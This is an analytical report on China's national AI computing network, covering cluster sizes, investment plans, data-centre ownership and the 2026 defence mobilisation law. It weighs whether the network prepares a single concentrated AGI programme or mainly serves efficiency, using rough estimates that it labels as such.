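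The white paper proposes combining data centres for much smaller jobs, in which a company adapts an existing model on a few dozen chips for a few days. The Shanghai manufacturer is a typical customer. With joint training, it could get the 64 chips it needs by using 40 in Guizhou and 24 in Gansu, if the line between the two sites was fast enough and both owners agreed to start the job at the same time.

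## Very large single sites and the state investment plan

A laboratory that wants to train the largest model it can needs one big training cluster more than a network. In the 100-billion-parameter example, one site with 10,000 chips finished training in 30 days, while ten sites with 1,000 chips each took about 70 days, even over very fast lines. One site also tends to have one owner, one kind of chip and one queue. Its engineers can use every chip for a single long run, then divide the same chips among fifty experiments, without asking the operators of nine other data centres to free up their machines.

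Manufacturers are trying to get more out of big sites with "supernodes", machines that fill one or more racks. An ordinary AI server usually links only eight cards directly. To reach a card in another server, data must pass through a processor and the data centre's network, which adds delay. A supernode links hundreds of cards directly, so engineers can split even the layers of a model across many more of them. Lenovo's Zhou Tao put the efficiency gain over traditional servers at more than 30 per cent, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), though Lenovo sells the machines. About 260 of Huawei's 384-chip Atlas 900 A3 supernodes would make a cluster of 100,000 chips.

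### From exploring to deploying

In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, planners promised only "feasibility studies" for ultra-large clusters, in Euclera's translation. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, likewise summarised the passage as a plan to explore building them. The clusters may also be smaller than "ultra-large" suggests, since Chongqing's government used the same phrase in June for clusters of 10,000 cards, a size that several Chinese companies had already built.

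The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) in half a sentence. After encouraging work on multimodal models, agents, robots and swarms, the planners promised to 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the whole sentence, which sets a direction for research but includes no computing cluster, budget or date. Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the Chinese term had appeared in AI plans since 2017, and preferred the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence". If that is right, the planners may have meant systems that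 handle many tasks, as today's chatbots do.

The wording on clusters was firmer in MIIT's own five-year plan for the information and communications sector, issued on 7 September. The ministry called for "orderly" deployment of AI clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more cards, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. It also wanted inference sites placed wherever users need them and more effort to make software work on Chinese chips, but it set no quota for those chips. China's first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards had opened a few weeks earlier, so MIIT was partly endorsing what companies had already done.

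### The 2 trillion yuan draft

Bloomberg reported on 9 June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a much more specific plan (*China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*). Its unnamed sources described spending of about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres across the country. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them and make sure they were connected. Local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including the AI chips, leaving little room for Nvidia. The agencies wanted to link the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028.

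Most of the money would come from government debt, including special bonds that run for more than ten years, and from state investment funds. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. The total excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg could not establish how their data centres would fit into the network. Related work on the power grid could bring the total to 5 trillion yuan. The sources also said discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

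Some of this was already public. When officials launched guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025, they projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years, as Trivium China pointed out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). The 2028 date matches MIIT's existing target for basic nationwide interconnection. The new elements were the 80 per cent share for local suppliers, the reliance on government debt and the leading role for the carriers.

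The government does not appear to have adopted the draft. Officials have since published several plans and figures on the same subject, and none repeats those three elements.

| Date | Sum | What it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 2 trillion yuan | data infrastructure, five years | not stated |
| June 2026, draft | about 2 trillion yuan | data centres, five years, without private firms' spending | mainly government debt and state funds |
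| July 2026, NDRC | 4 trillion yuan | new direct investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 | mainly companies |
| September 2026, MIIT | 3.8 trillion yuan | all information infrastructure, to the end of 2030 | not stated |

The NDRC's figure comes from Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) and MIIT's from China Daily. The NDRC's total is a forecast of spending by all investors, so the NDRC did not simply double the draft. The total relies mainly on companies and leaves, in the NDRC spokesman's words, "enormous room for private investment". At the same press conference, the NDRC warned local governments not to rush into building, according to China News Service.

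The State Council, China's cabinet, reviewed progress on computing networks on 11 September. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), it asked for better use of market mechanisms and closer coordination with the electricity supply, but announced no new programme. The government again promised the national computing network in a national plan for digital development in October and a plan for communications networks in November. In the November plan, it also repeated its promise of a unified platform for monitoring and scheduling. 第一财经's summaries of both plans contain no investment total or quota for Chinese chips.

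Government debt does not appear to have become the main source of money either. By July 2026 the NDRC had assigned 800 billion yuan to 1,417 major projects for the year, under a programme supported by long-term special bonds. A partial list of the fields covered, published by 第一财经, included river restoration, transport, water and underground pipes, with 160 billion yuan for pipes, but not computing. Separately, the Bank of China, the three carriers and an insurer announced in September at least 300 billion yuan of finance for the computing industry by 2030, according to Shanghai Securities News's *10万亿级大棋局* (2026).

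The carriers have moved towards Chinese chips even though no quota has been published. All five bidders in China Mobile's largest tender for supernodes offered machines with Chinese chips, and one supplier's share of the order was about 2.63 billion yuan.

Even if the State Council adopted the draft, private firms might still build more than the state. The draft's 2 trillion yuan, spread evenly over five years, is 100 billion a quarter. Tencent and Alibaba together had capital spending of about 120 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. Both sums are small compared with American spending. Bloomberg put the AI spending of the leading American companies at $725 billion for 2026, more than twelve times the draft's annual average, though building a data centre costs less in China.

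### The largest clusters and sites

China's largest publicly announced training cluster, with 100,000 Chinese-made cards, is in Zhengzhou, at the core node of the national supercomputing internet. The computer maker Sugon supplied it and calls it the Dawning 8000, or Dengfeng. CCTV counted more than 60,000 cards at the node in June, and an NDRC spokesman was still using that figure in the summer, so the remaining cards probably began operating in July or August.

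An engineer from one of Sugon's partners told CCTV that at its peak the machine does in one second what all of humanity could calculate in 200 years, according to 央视新闻's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026). If that means 8 billion people each doing one calculation per second, the peak is about 50 EFLOPS, or 500 TFLOPS for each of its 100,000 cards. The numerical precision is unknown, but that speed is plausible for a Chinese AI card at FP16. At 50 EFLOPS, the country's largest announced cluster would hold about 2 per cent of MIIT's national total for September.

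That is still a lot of computing for one model. This summer China Telecom opened a cluster of 10,000 cards, built from Chinese supernodes, in the Greater Bay Area. Liu Zhijun, who heads planning for the data centre there, told CCTV that the cluster could cut the training time for a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. If its cards are as fast as the Ascend 910C and run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, it could train such a model on about 8 trillion tokens in six months. The Zhengzhou cluster could do the same work in about a month if it ran as efficiently, which gets harder as a cluster grows. CCTV did not report a training run that used all 100,000 cards.

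Several other sites are as large or larger in electrical terms, but their owners have published less about the machines inside.

| Site | Size | Chips | Owner or operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou | 100,000 cards | Chinese, maker not named | Sugon companies | over 300 kinds of task in 26 fields |
| Greater Bay Area | 10,000 cards | Chinese supernodes | China Telecom | developers of large models |
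| Hohhot and Harbin | 10,000 cards each | not named | China Mobile | not named |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 160 megawatts | not named | not named | not named |
| Qingyang, Gansu (under construction) | 108 EFLOPS | not named | a private developer | not named |
| Datong, Shanxi (being expanded) | under 300 megawatts for the second phase | not named | ByteDance | presumably ByteDance itself |

The Ulanqab site shows why announced sizes need checking. When it opened in August, 第一财经 called it the largest single AI computing centre in the world and said it could run a million cards in parallel, with a capacity of a million PFLOPS. But its power supply is 160 megawatts, or 160 watts for each of a million cards, including cooling. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, as in Hohhot, the site could run about 140,000 cards. A million PFLOPS would also be nearly 40 per cent of the national total, whereas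 140,000 Ascend 910Cs would supply about 4 per cent.

The figure for Qingyang is the planned capacity of the finished building. Xinhua reported that the first phase will supply 108,000 PFLOPS, equivalent to nearly 140,000 Ascend 910Cs. The project's budget of 5.1 billion yuan comes to about 37,000 yuan per chip. A card that rents for 12 yuan an hour can earn more than 100,000 yuan in a year, so it almost certainly costs more than 37,000 yuan to buy. The budget probably pays for buildings and power equipment, and tenants will have to bring or finance the chips. They might install one very large cluster or thirty smaller ones.

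ByteDance may already have a larger cluster than Zhengzhou's. According to SemiAnalysis, it occupies about a fifth of the country's finished data centre capacity, and the new power connection at Datong alone could supply about 260,000 cards if AI chips used all of it. But ByteDance has not published the size of its training clusters, and its data centres also run TikTok's Chinese sister app and many other services.

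### China Mobile's 7 gigawatts

China Mobile is planning on a larger scale than any of these sites. In September 2026 China Daily reported that the carrier was deploying "gigawatt-level data parks" and that the contracted scale of its AI data centres exceeded 7 gigawatts. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, one gigawatt would power nearly 900,000 chips and 7 gigawatts about 6 million. Newer chips use more electricity, so the eventual number would be lower, though each chip would be faster.

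China Mobile is unlikely to fill 7 gigawatts with its own machines soon. Its chairman announced on 6 November that the company would spend more than 100 billion yuan on compute in 2027. He also said its AI capacity would double in each of the next two years, according to Shanghai Securities News. That would raise its capacity from the 73.8 EFLOPS it reported earlier in 2026 to about 300 EFLOPS. Ascend 910Cs with that capacity would need less than half a gigawatt.

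China Daily did not identify the other parties to the contracts. They could be local governments that have promised land and electricity, or internet companies that will rent whole buildings and install their own chips. Either would explain why the total is so much larger than China Mobile's own purchases. The chairman also said the company was preparing several ultra-large clusters in addition to its existing 10,000-card clusters, but gave no locations or sizes.

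### Whether there will be enough chips

MIIT's 2030 target requires much slower growth than China has recently achieved. AI capacity would have to grow by 40 per cent a year to rise about 4.5-fold, from 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026 to 9,800 by the end of 2030. If it kept growing by 146 per cent a year, as it did in the year to September, China would pass the target in early 2028.

Local plans are much more ambitious. Guangdong province hopes to have 4,000 EFLOPS at FP16 by 2030, according to the news portal 网易's *广东：到2030年，广东全域智算规模力争达到4000 EFlops（FP16）* (2026). In the past two years Hohhot has approved data centres with a planned capacity of about 1,140 EFLOPS. The plans of this one province and one city add up to more than half of the national target. MIIT either expects to beat its target easily or expects many local projects to fail.

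Chip supply is the most likely reason for caution. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warned that limited domestic output could delay the 2028 network. Chinese factories are also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, according to TechRadar's *China wants to spend nearly $300 billion on a national data center*. Without it, a finished processor cannot go into an AI card. The shortage affected Tencent in 2025, when its capital spending rose by only 3 per cent, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target. Its president said the company had long been unable to buy the cards it wanted, according to China Securities Journal.

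A rough calculation suggests that Chinese factories could nonetheless supply the national target of 9,800 EFLOPS without imports. China needs another 7,200 EFLOPS after September 2026, which is about 9.2 million Ascend 910Cs, or 2.2 million a year. The unsourced estimate of SMIC's 2026 output is slightly higher, at 2.6 million AI chips, but it may count smaller chips than the 910C, which contains two processors in one package. Factories would also have to replace cards that fail or become outdated, but output should grow and newer chips should be faster.

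The chip shortage would matter much more to anyone putting a very large number of chips in one place. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use about 4 per cent of SMIC's estimated output for 2026, and China could build several such clusters a year. A full gigawatt park would use about a third of that output. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the carriers all want the same chips, and demand already exceeds supply, so one buyer could fill a gigawatt park quickly only if others waited.

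Electricity is less of an obstacle. The China Electricity Council expects data centres' annual electricity use to grow by at least 100 billion kilowatt-hours each year until 2030. Each year's increase would keep about 11 gigawatts of new equipment running around the clock, enough for several gigawatt parks if the grid can deliver the power to them.

### One user or many

No published plan for these sites names a single laboratory or project as their user. According to Triolo, the Five-Year Plan includes support for compute leasing and for government purchases of computing services. MIIT wants a unified national market for computing services. Guo Mingjun, a division head at the State Information Centre, told CCTV that companies of all kinds could invest in ultra-large clusters, among other areas. Chongqing wants firms to take part in its 10,000-card clusters on market terms and to run them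 as low-cost "token factories", which suggests selling the output of finished models to many customers.

Bloomberg's account of the draft is similar. Its sources expected the network to spread AI through public services such as healthcare, transport and city management. None of them mentioned a national laboratory or a project to build AGI.

But a single tenant can rent an entire cluster. Like ByteDance, a state laboratory with enough money could lease a whole building without any change to the published plans. The government could pay for it through its purchases of computing services. A secret programme would not appear in a public plan anyway, so how officials and companies use the large clusters is better evidence.

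Zhengzhou is the only one of the largest clusters with much information about how it is used. CCTV reported that it was running over 300 kinds of task in 26 fields, including new materials, drug research and AI. Customers describe what they need in ordinary language, and the platform finds suitable machines. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, told Xinhua that better scheduling had raised use across the supercomputing internet from less than half of capacity to full load. Sugon has an interest in reporting that its machines are full. If Cao is right, though, the cluster is already in use, and a laboratory that wanted all 100,000 cards would have to wait for other customers' jobs to finish or be moved.

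## The case that the network prepares one concentrated AI programme

The argument that China is building the network for one concentrated AI programme has four premises:

1. The state can see the capacity: officials know where the chips are, what kind they are and who uses them.
2. The state can direct the capacity: officials can take chips from one user and give them to another.
3. The state can combine the capacity: engineers can make the chips work on one task.
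4. The state intends to do this for a single programme.

Officials can already see roughly 60 per cent of the country's AI capacity through the NDA's trial platform, and Chinese engineers can combine a few large sites if they have similar chips and dedicated lines between them. But a government that only wanted to fill idle data centres would also monitor them and improve their connections. The argument therefore depends on whether the state can direct chips that others are using, and whether it intends to.

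### Who owns the buildings and who owns the chips

The three state carriers own about a third of China's data centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, after holding most of the market in the 2010s. ByteDance's share of about a fifth may overlap with the carriers' share, since it rents nearly all its space and some of its landlords may be carriers. The rest of the market is fragmented. GDS and VNET, the two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, but they have won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders since 2024.

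These shares measure electrical power, not chips. A carrier's old telephone exchange full of ordinary servers adds as much to its share as an AI hall of the same size. If China Mobile rents a hall to ByteDance, China Mobile owns the building and ByteDance usually owns the chips. The government could tell China Mobile to end the lease, but the hall would be empty unless the government also took ByteDance's servers.

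The state can get access to the carriers' own chips much more easily. It controls the companies and appoints their leaders, so it can tell them whom to serve. Their customers have contracts, but a government willing to pay can buy those out. Suppose a firm has rented 1,000 cards for a year at 12 yuan per card-hour and has eight months left. Refunding those eight months would cost about 70 million yuan, a small sum for a national programme. The firm's lost work could cost much more, but the state might not have to pay for that.

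Some of the chips that Chinese companies use are outside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect the big internet companies to double the capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. The companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers. Beijing can give orders to the companies, but it can't stop a foreign landlord or government from cutting them off. If ByteDance or Alibaba openly joined a state crash programme, the company might lose this capacity when the programme needed it.

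### What mobilisation law lets the state take

China's legal power to take private equipment is older than the network. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (official English text, China Daily, 2020) lets the state "expropriate or requisition" the equipment, facilities and premises of organisations and individuals for defence mobilisation, with compensation. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the authorities could requisition public and private resources in a crisis.

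The legislature revised the more detailed National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. It defines mobilisation as measures to ensure a rapid change from peace to war and to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", as translated in China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

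The official text, published in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), sets out the procedure for mobilisation. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose it, the legislature's standing committee decides, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the commission can take the necessary measures before the standing committee decides, but they must report to the legislature at the same time.

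Threats to China's "development interests" now also justify mobilisation. The law does not define the term, and Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, argues that it is vague enough to cover sanctions or export controls. If he is right, Beijing could treat tighter American limits on AI chips as grounds for mobilisation. But any mobilisation would still have to serve national defence, so the law fits a military AI project much better than a commercial one.

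The April 2026 draft of the law has the clearest rules on taking civilian property. If reserves cannot meet the need quickly enough, governments from county level upwards may requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other goods used for production or services. Military units that want property must ask the government, which organises the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. Afterwards the government returns the property and compensates the owner for direct losses.

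The draft does not mention computing power, but servers and data centres plainly count as equipment and facilities. Unlike the draft, the adopted law also covers expropriation in its chapter on civilian resources. Kwiatkowski explains that requisition is temporary, whereas the state keeps what it expropriates. Expropriation is new to the mobilisation law, but the National Defense Law already allowed it in 2020. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* presents it as a new power, citing the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

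An AI laboratory could benefit from the draft if the armed forces requested a data centre and let the laboratory use it for military work. It could also benefit by taking on military research itself, because the draft requires suppliers of equipment, technology, data and software to military research to give that research priority during mobilisation. Hoffman notes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the older list did not include data and software. The draft does not entitle a civilian laboratory building AGI for the economy to anyone else's chips.

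The state carriers also have defence duties under the adopted law. Article 60 obliges telecoms and network security companies, among others, to support national defence during mobilisation and to train for it in peacetime, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026).

Other laws are less useful for obtaining chips. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, but this does not give the agencies machines. According to Xinhua, the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to promote the building of computing infrastructure.

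The mobilisation law also links monitoring to command. Governments must survey the resources available for mobilisation and keep the results up to date, and the organisations they survey must answer truthfully. Li Weihai, a law professor in Beijing, told the military newspaper China National Defence News that the state learns what resources it has through these surveys. Government departments must also pass relevant statistics to the mobilisation offices. The NDA and MIIT could therefore end up supplying their records of chips and customers, although the law does not name either agency's platform.

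Foreign and Chinese commentators disagree about what the revision means. OSW's *Amendment to China's National Defence Mobilisation Law* (2026), an analysis from a Polish state research centre, found the revision consistent with long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States, but found no grounds to connect it with a specific offensive in the near future. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, called the revision a way to protect peace and sovereignty. Neither position has much to do with AGI, and the law covers food, medicine and transport as well as technology.

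In an emergency, the state can legally direct almost any chip in mainland China. In peacetime, it can direct the carriers' chips through ownership and influence private companies with money and political pressure. The mobilisation law is poorly suited to a secret peacetime programme because its normal procedure starts with a vote and a presidential order.

Legal power also doesn't guarantee a quick result. China has about 70 per cent of the world's capacity to make drones, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its drone industry could meet only 60 per cent of wartime needs, mainly because civilian firms are hard to mobilise, according to Domino Theory. It could be harder still to switch chips from running a bank's software one day to training a military model the next.

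### A rough upper bound of 180 EFLOPS

The ownership shares allow a rough estimate of how much computing power the state could direct through its carriers without touching private companies' buildings:

$$2{,}185 \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{3}}_{\text{state carriers}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{suited to training}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{one chip type}} \approx 180 \text{ EFLOPS}$$

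The starting figure is MIIT's total for June 2026. The carriers' one-third share is a share of electrical power, so using it here assumes that AI chips are spread evenly across all owners' buildings. The two halves are illustrative, because nobody has published how much of the carriers' capacity is in proper training clusters or how much of that uses a single type of chip.

At FP16, 180 EFLOPS is the computing power of about 230,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, or more than 3.5 times the estimated peak of the Zhengzhou cluster. If those chips worked together as efficiently as one machine, they could train the trillion-parameter model from the Zhengzhou example in about eight days instead of a month.

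The result depends heavily on the assumptions. China Mobile reports only 73.8 EFLOPS of its own. If China Telecom and China Unicom each had as much, the three carriers would hold about 10 per cent of the national total instead of a third. But the one-third figure excludes local governments' data centres and the national supercomputing centres, and mobilisation could add private companies' chips.

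| Case | Share the state directs | Suited to training | One chip type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers' own chips, if all three match China Mobile | 10% | 50% | 50% | 55 EFLOPS |
| Carriers' third, fewer suitable chips | 33% | 25% | 25% | 46 EFLOPS |
| Carriers' third, main estimate | 33% | 50% | 50% | 180 EFLOPS |
| Carriers' third, more suitable chips | 33% | 75% | 75% | 410 EFLOPS |
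| Every owner, under full mobilisation | 100% | 50% | 50% | 550 EFLOPS |

The main estimate is an upper bound because it assumes the carriers drop every other customer. It also ignores the distance between sites. The 230,000 chips would be spread over many sites, and joint training looks practical across only two or three large ones.

The carriers have announced three 10,000-card clusters. If the cards match the 910C, the clusters have about 23 EFLOPS in total, less than half of Zhengzhou's estimated peak. A government that wanted the biggest possible training run today would do better to take over Zhengzhou or approach ByteDance than to gather chips through the network.

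Besides one big training run, though, a concentrated programme would need to run smaller experiments and the finished model, and separate sites are good enough for both. The network might therefore help most by moving experiments and ordinary customers to other sites, so that the few largest clusters could be used for training.

### What the analysts argue about intent

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives the clearest picture of a concentrated Chinese programme. In it, China's leaders nationalise AI research in mid-2026. They merge the leading companies' work under an invented company, DeepCent, and build a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power station on the east coast. The merged group has almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the zone.

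That date has passed, and the public evidence looks very different from the scenario. The largest announced cluster, in Zhengzhou, serves many customers at once. A secret zone is possible, but if it took most of the country's new chips, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the carriers would be short of them, and their spending has been rising. The zone in the scenario is also a single huge site, which would need physical security and a power station much more than a national scheduling platform.

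Hoffman makes a stronger case for preparation because she relies on Chinese documents. She argues that the mobilisation system treats AI developers, infrastructure operators and models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as assets it can convert to military use. She cites a March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, which argued that civilian technology and infrastructure can be integrated directly into the combat system. She also cites the draft law, which promotes shared technical standards for civilian and military users. These standards would make it easier to move a military job to a civilian data centre, even if they were written for another reason.

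Her argument shows that Chinese planners want to be able to use civilian technology in a war, but not that they are preparing one concentrated AI programme. An army could use thousands of scattered data centres to analyse satellite images, translate intercepted messages or plan deliveries, and each of those jobs could run well at a single site. An efficient scheduler would suit these uses better than a giant training cluster.

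In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer argues that the government can do little more to speed up chipmaking, which is now an engineering problem, but can get more from the chips China already has. Besides the network and tighter planning of local building, she points to the Five-Year Plan's support for public cloud services, which would move organisations off their own small installations. She cites CAICT data that put China's use of cloud services at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

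The cloud policy fits poorly with the view that China is building a single command system. It would move work to companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so more of the country's computing would depend on private firms. A planner who wanted to keep chips free for a state laboratory would be unlikely to move government offices onto those firms' clouds. However, the policy would also put more machines under fewer operators, so the state would have to deal with fewer companies to reach them.

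Other analysts describe an industrial policy with many users. In *Full Stack*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that Beijing supports AI at every level from chips to applications so that China can lead the field by 2030. They expected this support to speed up Chinese AI, partly through subsidised compute. *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*, published in The Strategist, compared the approach to China's earlier support for electric cars, batteries and solar power, in which the state helped many firms grow until they dominated the market.

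Even some security analysts explain East Data West Computing in ordinary economic terms. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the national security think tank SCSP, lists the same regional and energy aims for the policy as Chinese officials do. But these are the policy's stated aims, which would not reveal a hidden purpose.

Evidence that Chinese leaders want AGI would only slightly strengthen the case for concentration. In DigiChina's forum, the writer Johanna Costigan called official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse", though she stressed that they exist. CSET found Chinese scientists pursuing AGI by a different route in Wuhan, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone are working on AI agents that learn by interacting with the real world. Planners hope to extend the approach across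 the country. A government that took this route seriously might want AGI very much and still prefer many local projects to one enormous training cluster.

The evidence favours Schaefer's explanation, that the network is meant to improve efficiency, over a plan for one concentrated AI programme. That aim explains the vouchers, the marketplaces, the restrictions on local building and the effort to find customers for western data centres. A concentrated programme would explain the interest in very large clusters, but companies that sell AI services want those too. Such a programme wouldn't explain why the state spends so much effort on small firms and half-empty centres with unpopular chips.

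### An efficiency network that the state could later command

A middle position is that officials are building the network to reduce waste and get a tool for emergencies as a by-product. MERICS, a Berlin research institute, comes close to this view. It described the network as a way to use resources more efficiently and wrote that Beijing also hopes to organise the enormous amounts of computing power needed to train AI models.

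Dong Fang Hong, a defence think tank in Beijing, argued in an article reported by Domino Theory that a large economy's resources are only potential ones unless the state can quickly identify, organise and legally allocate them. The article was about defence mobilisation in general, but the computing network would help the state identify and organise resources, and the revised law helps it allocate them legally.

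If a government suddenly wanted 50,000 identical chips for a military model, officials without the network would have to phone data centres, ask what they had, check whether the machines were compatible and arrange long-distance lines. That could take months. With good records, common interfaces and fast lines already in place, they might have a list of sites within a day. They would still have to remove existing customers, adapt software and join the sites before they could use the chips as one machine.

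This is what financial traders call an option: the right to do something later without an obligation to do it. A rough estimate of its value to the state is

$$\text{value} = p \times (\text{benefit of faster access}) - \text{extra cost today}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the state will want to use it. The extra cost is small because the state would want most of the monitoring, standards and cables anyway. The option can therefore be worth having even if officials think they will probably never need it. That also means that its existence is poor evidence that they plan to.

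Using the option would become more disruptive as the network succeeded. An idle data centre can switch to a state project without interrupting anyone's work. If the same centre is running a hospital's diagnostic system, a bank's fraud checks and a city's traffic control, taking its chips would cause trouble across the economy. Hoffman cites a similar worry in a Chinese article, about whether the state could keep mobilising resources through a long war without setting off wider economic and social risks. Officials would probably first take idle chips and those used by research customers, then those running companies' less urgent work.

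The middle position fits the evidence best. It accounts for both the commercial design of the platforms and the state's legal powers, without assuming a secret plan. But it is hard to disprove, because a government could use almost any national infrastructure in wartime, from railways to hospitals. To make the claim informative, its supporters should look for preparations that a purely commercial network would not need, such as rules that let the state interrupt customers' jobs or drills in which data centres hand over their chips.

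### Observations that would tell the readings apart

An observation is useful if it is much more likely under one reading than the other. If $C$ is concentration, $E$ is efficiency and $O$ is the observation, the rule for updating is

$$\frac{P(C \mid O)}{P(E \mid O)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(O \mid C)}{P(O \mid E)}$$

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the network is preparation for one concentrated programme and a 90 per cent chance that it is for efficiency. A new fact that is nine times as likely under the first explanation as under the second would raise the 10 per cent to 50. A fact that is only one and a half times as likely would raise it to about 14 per cent. Several weak signs may have the same cause, in which case the analyst should not count them separately.

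Priority for one user is strong evidence of a concentrated programme only if it covers data centres with different owners. ByteDance naturally puts its own models first on the chips it controls. A standing order that China Mobile, China Telecom and a provincial data centre must all run one laboratory's jobs first would be much stronger evidence, because no ordinary market would produce it.

It would be just as informative if paying customers were displaced from a computing cluster whose operator was not bankrupt. A small test like the one at Purple Mountain Laboratories, where the displaced user had agreed, would not count. The sign to look for is many companies losing capacity in the same few months, especially at the largest clusters.

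Dedicated lines are harder to interpret, because China Telecom has already tested them for joint training and any company that runs out of electricity at one site may want to connect that site to another. They would be stronger evidence of one concentrated AI programme if the state paid for several terabits per second between two or three very large sites and kept other traffic off the lines.

Uniform chips are only weak evidence of one concentrated AI programme, because China's self-reliance policy and American export controls both push data centres towards Huawei. Buying one model of chip also makes maintenance cheaper. Uniformity across linked sites with several owners would be slightly stronger evidence than a large order by a single company.

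MIIT and the NDA now publish national totals regularly. If they stopped, the government might be hiding a crash programme, but officials also withhold figures that embarrass them. China's statistics bureau suspended its youth unemployment rate for several months in 2023 after it reached a record. It would be more suspicious if reporting stopped only for the largest AI sites and continued for ordinary data centres.

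Under the mobilisation law, the NDRC and military departments draw up a catalogue of construction projects and products closely related to defence. Under the draft, officials must consult the military when they plan or approve a listed project, and builders must meet defence requirements. Adding AI data centres to the catalogue would be good evidence of preparation for military use, though not necessarily for one programme.

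The ratios in the table are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Observation | If the state is preparing one concentrated programme | If the network is for efficiency | How strongly it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for one named user | several owners must run its jobs first | price, urgency and chip type decide | strong, about 10 to 1 |
| Displaced commercial tenants | paying customers lose chips at the largest sites | operators look for more customers | strong, about 10 to 1 |
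| Rules or drills for handing over chips | data centres practise interrupting jobs for the state | data centres practise recovering from faults | moderate, about 4 to 1; also fits the middle position |
| Dedicated links between few sites | the state reserves very fast lines for two or three large sites | many sites share lines | moderate, about 3 to 1 |
| AI data centres in the defence catalogue | the military helps to set their design | ordinary building rules apply | moderate, about 3 to 1; also fits the middle position |
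| Sudden silence in public reporting | figures for the largest AI sites stop while others continue | officials keep advertising capacity and use | weak to moderate, about 2 to 1 |
| Uniform chips | linked sites buy the same model | sites keep mixed chips and rely on software to manage them | weak, about 1.5 to 1 |
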